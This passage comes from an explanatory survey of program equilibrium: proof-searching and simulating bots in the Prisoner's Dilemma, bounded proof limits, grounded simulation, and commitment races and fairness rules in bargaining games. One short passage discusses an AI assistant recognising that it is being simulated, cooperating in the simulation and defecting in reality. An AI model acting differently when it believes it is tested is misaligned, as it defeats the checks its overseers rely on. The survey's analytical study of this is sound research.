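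DUPOC(k) gets 3 and CUPOD(k) gets −1. DUPOC(k) exploits CUPOD(k), but the outcome is Pareto-efficient because any other outcome would give DUPOC(k) less. This also shows a risk in the advice to institutions, because if only one of two CUPOD-like institutions changes its policy to resemble DUPOC, it may exploit the other. Both would have to change to reach mutual cooperation.

### Proving that a search has failed

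CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k) because its search for a proof fails. DUPOC(k) could cooperate in return only if it proved within k symbols that CUPOD(k)'s search fails. S can always prove that a failed search failed, by checking every string of at most k symbols, but that proof would be enormously longer than k. There might be a shorter proof, but Duclaux and colleagues use a self-contradicting program to show that it cannot always fit within k symbols:

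```
AntiBot(k)(opponent_text):
    if there is a proof of at most k symbols that
       AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k):
        return COOPERATE
    else:
        return DEFECT
```

Suppose AntiBot(k) plays against its own copy and finds a proof of at most k symbols that the copy defects. Both then cooperate, so the proof has a false conclusion, which is impossible if S is sound. The search must therefore fail, and AntiBot(k) defects, although S has no proof of this with at most k symbols. So S cannot always prove within k symbols what a program does after a failed k-symbol search. If it could, it could prove that AntiBot(k) defects, and AntiBot(k) would find that proof and cooperate.

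This shows that such a proof is sometimes longer than the search limit, but not how much longer, or whether the same is true in other matches. Duclaux and colleagues connect these questions to an open problem about consistency. If S had a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols, a few more lines would turn it into whatever proof a program was searching for, and the search would succeed. A proof that the search fails therefore also shows that S has no contradiction of up to about k symbols.

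Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S can prove Con(n) for any particular n. Duclaux and colleagues use the term "bounded consistency problem" for the question of whether S can do so in about n symbols. The logician Pavel Pudlák discusses such proofs in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016). Con(n) is short, because writing n takes only about log n symbols, but its shortest proof has at least *n*^ε symbols for some constant ε greater than 0. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports an upper bound by Pudlák, which is polynomial in n for a large class of natural theories.

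These bounds leave a wide range. If the shortest proof of Con(*n*) had about √*n* symbols, a program with a limit of a million symbols would need about a thousand to prove Con(1,000,000). If it had about *n*² symbols, the program would need a trillion.

### Outcomes that remain undecided

The problem affects matches between quite simple programs. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly that of CUPOD(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC(k), its search fails, so it cooperates. DUPOC(k) cooperates in return only if it can prove within k symbols that this search fails, and nobody knows whether it can. The difficulty arises because CupodTrollBot uses a proof search to compare the two texts. If it compared them directly, as CliqueBot does, it would behave the same way, but DUPOC(k) could prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates once k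 was reasonably large.

Another example is DBot, which runs its opponent against DefectBot and then takes the opposite action. DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC(k). To prove that DBot cooperates, DUPOC(k) would have to prove that its own search fails against DefectBot.

The problem also affects the bounded version of PrudentBot. When it meets a copy of itself or DUPOC, it has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which requires showing that a search fails. The original PrudentBot used a stronger proof system for this test, but Duclaux and colleagues note that the bounded version has no stronger system available and can only use a larger budget.

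The table gives the payoffs in these matches for large k, with the first program's payoff first:

| Match | If the proofs fit within k symbols | If they do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC and CupodTrollBot | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| DUPOC and DBot | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| PrudentBot and DUPOC | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| PrudentBot and CUPOD | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |

Short proofs would lead to mutual cooperation in the first four matches. If the proofs are too long, two PrudentBots defect against each other, although each is willing to cooperate with a program it can verify. Short proofs would have the opposite effect when PrudentBot meets CUPOD. CUPOD could prove that PrudentBot defects and would defect too, so an efficient but exploitative outcome would become inefficient.

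Duclaux and colleagues show that CUPOD against CIMCIC, another open problem from 2022, could end in three ways. If CIMCIC(k) finds its proof, both cooperate. If only CUPOD(k) finds its proof, both defect. If neither does, CIMCIC(k) defects while CUPOD(k) cooperates. Each proof would again require S to prove, in about k symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction up to about k symbols long.

Their library of 12 programs, which does not include PrudentBot, gives 78 pairings, counting each program paired with a copy of itself. They prove the outcomes of 69. The other nine depend on the bounded consistency problem. By default, they report these nine as if the proofs do not fit, but they call this a convention and repeat their analysis with the opposite assumption.

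### Willing partners who still defect

Two copies of DUPOC can also both defect simply because k is too small for any proof, as Critch notes. A limit of 10 is too short even to contain the sentence that DUPOC(10) needs to prove, so DUPOC(10) behaves exactly like DefectBot. Two copies of DUPOC(10) get 0 each, but they would get 2 each with a large enough limit.

One small limit is enough to prevent cooperation. Suppose Row submits DUPOC(k) with a large k and Column submits DUPOC(10). Column's program defects because a limit of 10 is too small for the proof it needs. Row's program can't find a proof that Column's program cooperates, because Column's program doesn't, so Row's program defects too and both designers get 0. Raising Row's limit further wouldn't change this.

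A large limit may still be too small if the opponent's code is hard to analyse. Critch and colleagues give the example of "spaghetti code", which is so tangled that it is hard to follow. If such a program cooperates unconditionally, DUPOC(k) exploits it. If the program also requires proof of cooperation, both defect and do worse than if they had cooperated.

For example, suppose Row submits DUPOC(k) with a large k. Column submits a program that, like the unconditional cooperator described earlier, first checks a trillion numbers for a counterexample to some conjecture. It defects if it finds one and otherwise behaves like DUPOC(k). None of the numbers is a counterexample, but Row's program cannot prove this within k symbols, so it defects. Column's program completes its check and looks for a proof that Row's program cooperates. No such proof exists, so Column's program defects too. Both get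 0, although the two programs could have cooperated if the designer of Column's program had left out the check.

Row could avoid this by raising k far enough, or Column could by simplifying its code. Critch's G-fair programs search further when their opponent's code is longer, but this helps little here. The check adds only a few lines to Column's code, so the extra search allowance barely grows, while the proof Row needs becomes enormously longer.

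## Cooperation through mutual simulation

A program can find out what tangled code does by running it, without proving anything about it. DUPOC(k) defects against the cooperator that first checks a trillion numbers, because no proof that it cooperates is short enough. A program that runs this cooperator and copies the result has to go through the trillion checks, but it then cooperates too, and both designers get 2. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's outputs, but that anyone with a copy can run it.

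### Why two copying programs never halt

The simplest program of this kind is the following:

```
CopyBot(opponent_text):
    run the opponent against CopyBot
    return the action it takes
```

CopyBot works well for a designer who submits first and lets the other designer see it, because the second designer can then earn 2 by cooperating and only 0 by defecting. But when two CopyBots meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. Each run needs an action from the next before it can return its own, so no run ever returns one. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the code, but the chain has no last run to determine the outcome. CopyBot also cannot stop at a fixed depth, because every run receives the same input and so has no information about its depth in the chain.

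### Grounded simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the chain with a small random chance of cooperating without looking:

```
GroundedBot(e)(opponent_text):
    with probability e:
        return COOPERATE
    otherwise:
        run the opponent against GroundedBot(e)
        return the action it takes
```

When two copies meet, each run has probability *e* of being the last. The last run cooperates, the run that started it copies this, and so on up the chain to the program playing the game. Both programs therefore cooperate with certainty for any *e* above 0. If *e* is 0.05, a chain averages 20 runs, including the real one, and exceeds 100 about 0.6% of the time.

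Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability *p* against the grounded program. The grounded program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*. Each unit of this probability is worth 3 to the opponent, whose own cooperation costs it *p*, so the opponent expects

3[*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*] − *p* = 3*e* + *p*(2 − 3*e*).

This payoff rises with *p* when *e* is below 2/3, so full cooperation is the best reply and gives the opponent 2. When *e* equals 2/3, the opponent gets 2 whatever it does. Two grounded programs therefore form a program equilibrium if neither value of *e* exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above 0. One positive value is enough because a single random exit ends the chain of simulations.

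The designer still has to choose *e*, and a smaller value gives better protection but longer chains:

| *e* | Average runs in a chain | Payoff of a pure defector | Payoff of the grounded program against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.67 |

So the grounded program can be exploited, unlike DUPOC, although its designer can make the expected loss as small as they like. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) calls the long simulation chains a little wasteful, because the repeated back and forth yields no new information. Oesterheld agrees but says a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the chain's length at random and skip the intermediate runs.

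Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The random exit corresponds to the first round. The same construction turns any strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move into a program for a game played once, and the program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy.

The two programs can differ in wording and programming language, but the designers must ground them in the same action, cooperation. If both programs defect in the random exit, the last run defects, every other run copies it, and both designers get 0. If one program exits by cooperating and the other by defecting, each with probability 0.05, the action depends on which program's run ends the chain. Each program then cooperates about half the time, and the designers expect about 0.95 and 1.05 instead of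 2 each.

Like FairBot, the grounded program cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting. Oesterheld isn't sure that this is a mistake. A strategic designer might choose at random between CooperateBot, a program that tests how its opponent treats CooperateBot, another that tests how its opponent treats that tester, and so on. A program that defects against CooperateBot gains 1 if it faces CooperateBot itself, but loses 2 if it faces the first tester, which defects in response. Filan objects that most things that "cooperate" unconditionally, such as a water bottle, are not part of anyone's strategy. Oesterheld accepts that many entries in an actual tournament are just badly written, and that a program should mostly try to exploit them.

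### Meeting a program that searches for proofs

Two designers who both want robust cooperation may choose different methods. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that this need not matter. Let P be "the grounded program cooperates with DUPOC". The argument takes three steps:

1. If P has a proof, DUPOC finds it and cooperates.
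2. If DUPOC cooperates, so does the grounded program, because it cooperates in its random exit and otherwise copies DUPOC.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and both programs cooperate.

Playing against the grounded program is thus much like playing against a copy of oneself. With CIMCIC, the result doesn't need Löb's theorem, because CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's, and step 2 is such a proof.

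PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot, but the grounded program cooperates with DefectBot with probability *e*. The original PrudentBot therefore defects against the grounded program, and at *e* = 0.05 it gets 0.15 while the grounded program gets −0.05. Oesterheld relaxes the test so that the opponent only has to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − *e*, or 0.95 in this example. With this change and *e* between 0 and 2/3, any two of DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the grounded program cooperate and are in equilibrium. CliqueBot remains incompatible with all four.

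These proofs concern programs with unlimited time to search. Oesterheld sets aside limits on proof length, which matter most for PrudentBot.

### Three or more players

Cooper and colleagues show why the obvious extension to three players, simulating both of the others with probability 1 − *e*, fails. At *e* = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, those start 3.6, and those start almost 7, so the simulations multiply faster than the random exits end them. A run that doesn't exit at once finishes only if both its simulations do, so the probability *f* that a run ever finishes satisfies *f* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*f*². For *e* below 1/2, the solution that applies is *e*/(1 − *e*), or about 5% here. Raising *e* to 1/2 or more makes every run finish, but the programs then act without simulating the others at least half the time.

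A program can avoid the problem by simulating one randomly chosen opponent. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives 1 to everyone and each defector keeps 2, provided *e* is at most 1/3. The program can respond to a defection without knowing who defected first, because its own defection punishes everyone.

In some games, no program that simulates one opponent at a time can sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues describe one in which players 2 and 3 can each give 3 to everyone or keep 8, while player 1 can only transfer 3 from one of them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 3 and sees a defection, player 3 may have defected first or may be punishing player 2, so player 1 can't tell which of them to take 3 from.

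Their solution changes how the programs use randomness. Each program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and can choose what list to pass on to the programs it simulates. Suppose *e* is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.05, so the program treats itself as being in round four of an imaginary repeated game. It then does the following:

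1. It runs all the programs, including itself, on the list with the first three numbers removed. The list now begins with 0.02, so they act at once, as in round one.
2. It runs them again with two numbers removed, which puts them in round two, and again with one removed, which puts them in round three.
3. It looks at the history of all three rounds and chooses its action.

Every simulation is in an earlier round than the program that started it, so all of them finish. Many are duplicates, however, and if the programs rerun them each time, the expected running time is infinite when *e* is small. Each program has only one distinct simulation per round, so if the programs store and reuse results, the expected time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/*e*. The programs can also access more than the last move, so Player 1 can look up who defected first and fine that player.

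### Shared and private randomness

If all the programs receive the same list, they all simulate the same history. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. When *e* is small enough, such programs have an equilibrium for any payoffs that the players could reach with a shared lottery and that give each player more than its minimax payoff.

The theorem requires a lot of agreement between the programs. A program that uses private random numbers could behave differently when simulated than when actually run, so the others treat any use of them as a deviation and may punish it. Filan points out that there are many public sources of randomness and many ways to turn them into rounds. Oesterheld concedes that the match with repeated games depends on all the programs using the same source of randomness and the same *e*. Programs with different values of *e* still finish, but their play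 is harder to predict.

Without a shared list, each program passes its own random numbers to its simulations, and the programs imagine different histories. One may see a defection and punish it while another sees nothing but cooperation. Cooper and colleagues show what this costs with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14, and they get nothing.
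- If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third does. A single lawyer cannot stop a defector.

With a shared list, cooperation is an equilibrium, because the other two pirates notice a defection together and both hire the lawyer. If the lists are private, pirate 1's program can defect with probability 3/4 and use the random numbers so that each of the other programs detects this with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 actually does. Both therefore hire the lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 gets 9 when they do. Otherwise she gets 14 if she defected and 10 if she didn't. She averages at least 10.75, so she gains by deviating. If the others punish by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66.

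Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, the pirates cannot fully cooperate in any equilibrium where their programs use each other's code only by running it. They exclude programs that punish by refusing to halt. Tennenholtz's identical programs can achieve full cooperation, so here the pirates have to choose between his brittle equilibrium and a worse outcome.

The loss does not arise in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions, because two independent punishments then add up whether or not they coincide. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem with private randomness. It covers all payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently and that are above the minimax level. The game with the fines and the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma used here are both of this type. In the game with the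 fines, player 2 gains 5 by defecting, then loses 3 to player 1's fine and 3 to player 3's defection if both notice, so cooperation holds when *e* is below 1/6.

### Recursive joint simulation

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical shared device that takes two agents' source code, simulates the agents playing each other, and shows both real agents the result before they act.

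One simulation is not enough to produce cooperation if the simulated agents have no device of their own. An agent that sees a simulation then knows that it is not itself simulated, so its choice cannot affect the other agent's move, and it defects. Both agents defect whatever the simulation showed, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents use the device as well, and the agents inside that simulation, and so on. Each time, the device fails to run a simulation with a small probability, say 1%, and the agents at that level must act at once. Every agent sees the simulations below it but can't tell whether there are others above. Suppose both agents defect if they have seen a defection in any simulation and cooperate otherwise. An agent that has seen only cooperation expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating. Defecting gets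 it 3 if it is real, which has probability 0.01. Otherwise the agents above see the defection and defect too, so the real payoff is 0. The expected payoff from defecting is therefore 0.03. Cooperation is an equilibrium for any failure probability up to 2/3, the same limit as for *e*.

The main theorem is that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real encounter to the last. Only the real encounter determines payoffs, but the probability that a given round is the real one falls each round by the same factor that players in a repeated game use to discount later payoffs. Any strategies therefore have the same expected payoffs in both games, so the folk theorem for repeated games also holds for this game, with any number of players.

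Bad equilibria also carry over, including mutual defection. In another, one agent has to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations below it is divisible by 10, which at a 1% refusal rate gives the two agents payoffs of about 1.69 and 2.10. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to agree to use the device only if it leaves all of them better off than without it. That condition would rule out equilibria worse than mutual defection for either player, but no such equilibria exist, and the lopsided ones would remain.

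The players in this game are the agents themselves, not their designers, so joint simulation is a step towards the theory of agents' own reasoning that Conitzer and Oesterheld asked for.

### When only one player can simulate

Sometimes only one side has code that the other can run. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this case when simulation is costly. In the paper's example, Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Alice expects it to defect and declines, so neither gains anything.

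Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, Bobble, and learn what it will do. This creates a new equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and trusts it only if it cooperates in the simulation. The rest of the time, she trusts it without simulating. Either option is worth $16,250 to her on average. Bobble expects $25,000 whether it cooperates or defects, because defecting earns it $150,000 but succeeds only when Alice doesn't simulate, which is one sixth of the time. Both do better than they did without simulation, although Alice walking away is still an equilibrium.

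Cheaper simulation would make Bobble defect less often but would not change how often Alice simulates. At a cost of $1,000, she would still simulate with probability 5/6, because that probability keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but Bobble would defect only 1% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that sufficiently cheap simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle. This means that if the simulated player committed to an action first and the other player then gave its best reply, both would prefer the outcome to every equilibrium of the original game.

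One-sided simulation doesn't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the simulator always gives its best reply to the other player's simulated action, as Kovařík and colleagues assume. The best reply to cooperation is to defect, so both players defect and get a payoff of 0, unless the simulator has committed to copying the simulated action.

In other games, simulation harms someone. In a zero-sum game it can benefit only the simulator. It can also hurt the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary, as in this game, where Row can simulate Column:

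| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Column plays left, which is better for it whatever Row does, and Row plays down. Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. If Row simulates Column, Column can play right, knowing that Row will see this and play up. Column then gets 2 and Row gets 1.

The ability to simulate can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two partners can start a business worth 100 to each, after which the first protects the profits with a four-letter password. The second would gain from stealing the money but would go to prison after a wrong guess, so it doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. If the second can simulate the first choosing the password with little computation, it will learn the password and steal the money. The first foresees this and refuses to start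 the business. The example works only if a simulation reveals even the results of the other player's random choices.

### What a simulated agent can know

Alice would gain nothing by spending $7,000 on a simulation if Bobble's assistant could recognise the simulation, cooperate in it and then defect in reality. Such a simulation would be no better than the black-box tests described earlier. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the assistant either never learns whether Alice has simulated it or can't act on that knowledge. In Cooper and colleagues' design, a simulated program can't tell how many rounds come after its own.

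Recursive joint simulation also requires that simulated agents care only about what happens in the real world. An agent that valued the payoffs inside its own simulation could always gain by defecting there.

Such an agent must also estimate how likely it is to be real, and philosophers disagree about how to form beliefs of this kind. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, for example, experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss and erase her memory in between, and philosophers dispute what probability she should give to heads on waking. Kovarik and colleagues argue that most of this dispute doesn't affect their result, because it arises when an agent can face the same decision more than once without knowing it. Before acting, the agents in their game see how many simulations lie below them, and no two levels in the same run see the same number. Two of the three standard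 methods then give the same answer as in a repeated game: the chance of being real equals the chance that the device refuses, however many simulations the agent has seen.

The assumption that agents can't tell simulation from reality is harder to defend. Kovarik and colleagues consider two objections. An undetectable simulation may be impossible in principle, for instance if consciousness can't be simulated and an agent can tell whether it is conscious. It may also be impossible in practice, because a capable agent could run some randomly chosen experiment that exposes the simulation. An agent that believes with probability *x* that it is real expects 3*x* from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so even an inconclusive clue makes it defect if it raises *x* above 2/3.

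## Incompatible demands over how to share the gains

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is an obvious target for both designers, and the difficulty is reaching it without being exploited. Many other games, which game theorists call bargaining problems, have several efficient outcomes that the players rank differently. In these games, programs that can read each other can still reach an inefficient outcome because each is written to accept only the outcome that favours its own side.

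The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The crash is the only inefficient outcome. Each driver does best to go straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other goes straight, so neither action dominates. If the drivers don't randomise, there are two equilibria, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

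A division game gives the players more ways to disagree. They have 100 units to share, and each names a demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is efficient and also a Nash equilibrium, since a player who demanded more would get nothing and one who demanded less would get less. Letting the players' programs read each other doesn't rule out any of these splits. Each player's minimax payoff is 0, because the other can demand everything, so Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows any split in a program equilibrium.

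### Two programs that both demand 60

Suppose the designers choose between two programs. Insist demands 60 whatever it reads. Adapt demands 40 if its opponent's text matches Insist's, and 50 otherwise.

| | Column submits Adapt | Column submits Insist |
|---|---|---|
| **Row submits Adapt** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Row submits Insist** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Two copies of Insist each demand 60, for a total of 120, and both get nothing. Each has the other's complete text, which shows that the other will demand 60. The best reply to that is 40, but Insist demands 60 whatever it reads. The designers are therefore playing a game of Chicken, in which choosing Insist is equivalent to going straight, and they have to choose before either program reads the other.

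Both designers can end up submitting Insist if they are wrong about what the other will submit. If a designer thinks the other will submit Adapt with probability *f*, she expects 60*f* from Insist and 50*f* + 40(1 − *f*) = 40 + 10*f* from Adapt, so Insist is better when *f* exceeds 0.8. If each designer is 90% sure that the other will submit Adapt, both therefore submit Insist and get 0.

Such beliefs can be reasonable. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. The first person prefers slot 1 and the second prefers slot 2. Each expects the other to submit a program that holds out for its designer's preferred slot but gives way to any program that always names the other slot. This expectation is sensible because such a program gets the preferred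 slot against opponents that yield and avoids a clash with those that never do. The best response is to submit a program that always names one's own preferred slot. Both people do this, and the meeting never takes place. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, meaning that each program is the best choice given its designer's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

Accurate beliefs make failure rarer but don't rule it out. Suppose each designer submits Insist with probability 0.2. Each then expects a payoff of 48 from either program, so neither can gain by changing, but both submit Insist 4% of the time.

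### Delays and different standards of fairness

Demands can also clash because a commitment takes time to become visible. The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because neither can verify the other's lock immediately, both may lock in 60% before seeing that the other has done the same.

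Two AIs can make incompatible demands even if each knows exactly how the other makes its decisions. Suppose that each will lock in a demand for 60 out of 100 at a random moment in the next ten hours, but will demand 40 instead if it sees that the other has already locked in 60. If it takes an hour to verify that the other has locked in, there is a 19% chance that they lock in less than an hour apart, too close together for either to see the other's demand in time, and both get nothing. If verification takes six minutes, the chance falls to 2%.

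Faster verification doesn't help when the two sides disagree about what is fair. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get. When the two systems meet years later, they are locked into war.

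In the division game, both solutions give each player 50. But suppose Column can use at most 50 units. The Nash solution is still 50 each, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Row about 66.7 and Column 33.3, because the most Row could get (100) is twice the most Column could get (50). If Row's program rejects anything below 66.7 and Column's rejects anything below 50, no division is acceptable to both. The designers may know each other's standards in advance and still refuse to give way, because giving way would reward anyone who adopted a self-serving standard.

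### The advantage of committing first

In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. The other driver's best reply is to swerve, so the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains nothing by committing to defect, because the other player's best reply is also to defect.

Kokotajlo points out that an agent moves second, in this sense, if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own choice. An agent that can predict a commitment may therefore move second even if it acts earlier.

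The better predictor can be at a disadvantage. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) discuss a game that Slepnev described in 2011. A human and an artificial agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets that many dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the agent, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that it will foresee whatever she writes and choose its best response, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

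Writing 9 would have been reckless against an opponent that could not predict her, because she would have got nothing if it had written 5. She gets 9 because the agent can read her and adapts its demand to hers. Soares and Fallenstein call the result "uncomfortable", because greater predictive power should not harm an agent.

### The commitment race

If agents give in to commitments they learn about, each has a reason to commit before learning much about the others. Kokotajlo calls this the commitment races problem. It arises for agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent makes a threat if the victim is likely to give in. It also gives in to credible threats, unless it worries enough about its reputation.

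An agent needs time to work out which commitments are wise, but a rival may use that time to commit first. The agents would all do better if everyone learned more before committing, yet each can gain by committing a little earlier than the rest. They may therefore commit when they know least about the consequences.

One might object that any capable agent would foresee a disastrous clash and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the agent is under pressure to commit before it has thought enough to see the danger. To the objection that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, he answers that people can't bind themselves for life at will, whereas software could do so by altering its own code, and others would find the commitment easier to believe. Powerful AI systems might also have less reason to care about their reputations. He doesn't claim that disaster is the default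 outcome, and says he isn't certain the problem is big.

The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other until it has committed. Its writer soon found a "potentially fatal flaw" and fell back on the weaker claim that a version of the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. In the division game, an agent that doesn't look at its rival's demand can't be pushed down to 40, but two agents that don't look can both commit to demanding 60.

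### Conditional and updateless policies

Making a demand conditional on the other program doesn't by itself end the race. Adapt is conditional and never clashes with Insist, but Insist is profitable because Adapt accepts 40. A designer could instead submit a program that demands 50 from an exact copy of itself and 100 from everything else. Two such programs are in equilibrium, and Insist gets nothing against either. However, this program deters Insist only if the other designer learns of it before choosing. If the other designer has already submitted Insist, the program gets nothing, whereas Adapt would have got 40.

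A similar choice arises in Soares and Fallenstein's example of blackmail. A researcher can release a virus that will cost both the researcher and a wealthy AI agent $150 million, unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher has the agent's source code, can predict its behaviour perfectly, and will release the virus only if the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is $50 million cheaper than refusing. An agent that reasons this way will pay, so the researcher blackmails it.

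An updateless agent chooses a policy that covers everything it might observe, and keeps to it whatever it observes. A policy of paying loses $100 million, while refusing loses nothing because the researcher foresees the refusal and never releases the virus. The agent therefore refuses, and would refuse even if it saw that the virus had been released.

Yet the agent that writes 1 in Slepnev's game is also updateless. Refusing is effective against the researcher because the researcher's decision depends on what the agent would do. The human, by contrast, writes 9 because of a general idea about powerful predictors and can't check how this particular agent would respond. If the agent treats her 9 as fixed, refusing only reduces its payoff from 1 to 0. But if her general idea reflects how such agents usually behave, a policy of refusing might have discouraged her from writing 9.

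*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* suggests swerving for a natural boulder, but not for an agent that has made itself like a boulder because it expected others to swerve. To follow this advice, an agent has to know why its opponent is stubborn, and the opponent can hide the reason by sending a simple messenger with a fixed offer. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises the possibility that advanced AIs could respond to the beliefs and reasoning behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself, but calls this speculative.

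Two updateless agents have a further problem, because each would like to set its policy and have the other adapt. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes this as "precommitment warfare" in which neither side has an obvious way to commit first, and adds that nobody had derived a formal solution. Kokotajlo notes that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. No real agent can foresee all the consequences of its policy, so it must still decide how long to think before adopting one, and that decision restarts the race to commit first.

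### Accepting unfair demands only some of the time

An agent can remove the reward for excessive demands without refusing them all. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. The rule takes a standard of fairness as given. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalised the idea by giving each player its own set of outcomes that it does not consider exploitative.

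A program can apply the rule by accepting at random. Suppose that Row regards 50 each as fair, and that Column demands 60 and offers Row the remaining 40. If Row accepts with probability *p*, Column expects 60*p*, which is less than 50 whenever *p* is below 5/6. Row therefore accepts with probability just under 5/6, so Column expects slightly less than it would have got by asking for 50. Row expects about 33.3.

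Yudkowsky's later version gives a formula for every demand. In the division game, Row would accept a demand *d* above 50 with probability (50/*d*)^1.01. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, Column's expected payoff falls gently as its demand rises:

| Column demands | Row accepts with probability | Column expects | Row expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 83.2% | 49.9 | 33.3 |
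| 70 | 71.2% | 49.8 | 21.4 |
| 90 | 55.2% | 49.7 | 5.5 |

Row could protect itself just as well by refusing every demand above 50, but then two players whose standards differed by a hundredth of a unit might both get nothing. If Row accepted everything, Column would take nearly all of the 100 units.

The rule also removes the advantage of committing first. A program that has irrevocably committed to demanding 90 still averages less than 50 against the rule. Column may read Row's code, including the formula, but must not be able to predict the random draw. If it could, it would demand 60 when Row was about to accept and 50 otherwise, and would average about 58.

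Column can also get around the rule if, after a refusal, it can make the same demand of a second player who follows the rule. It then gets its 60 about 35 times out of 36, so it again expects about 58. Yudkowsky therefore says that a player must take the other player's alternatives into account when deciding how much to accept.

A gentle penalty also fails easily when Column can't tell its opponents apart. If about 1% of the players it might meet accept every demand, Column gains by asking for 60. A harsher penalty would prevent this, and people seem to impose harsher ones. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which one person proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders accepted 96% of even splits, 79% of $4 offers and 45% of $3 offers. Proposers therefore averaged $4.80 from an even split, $4.74 when they tried to keep $6, and $3.15 when they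 tried to keep $7. If Column can read each opponent's code, it can demand more from only those that accept everything, so the others don't need a harsher penalty.

### When both sides are sincere

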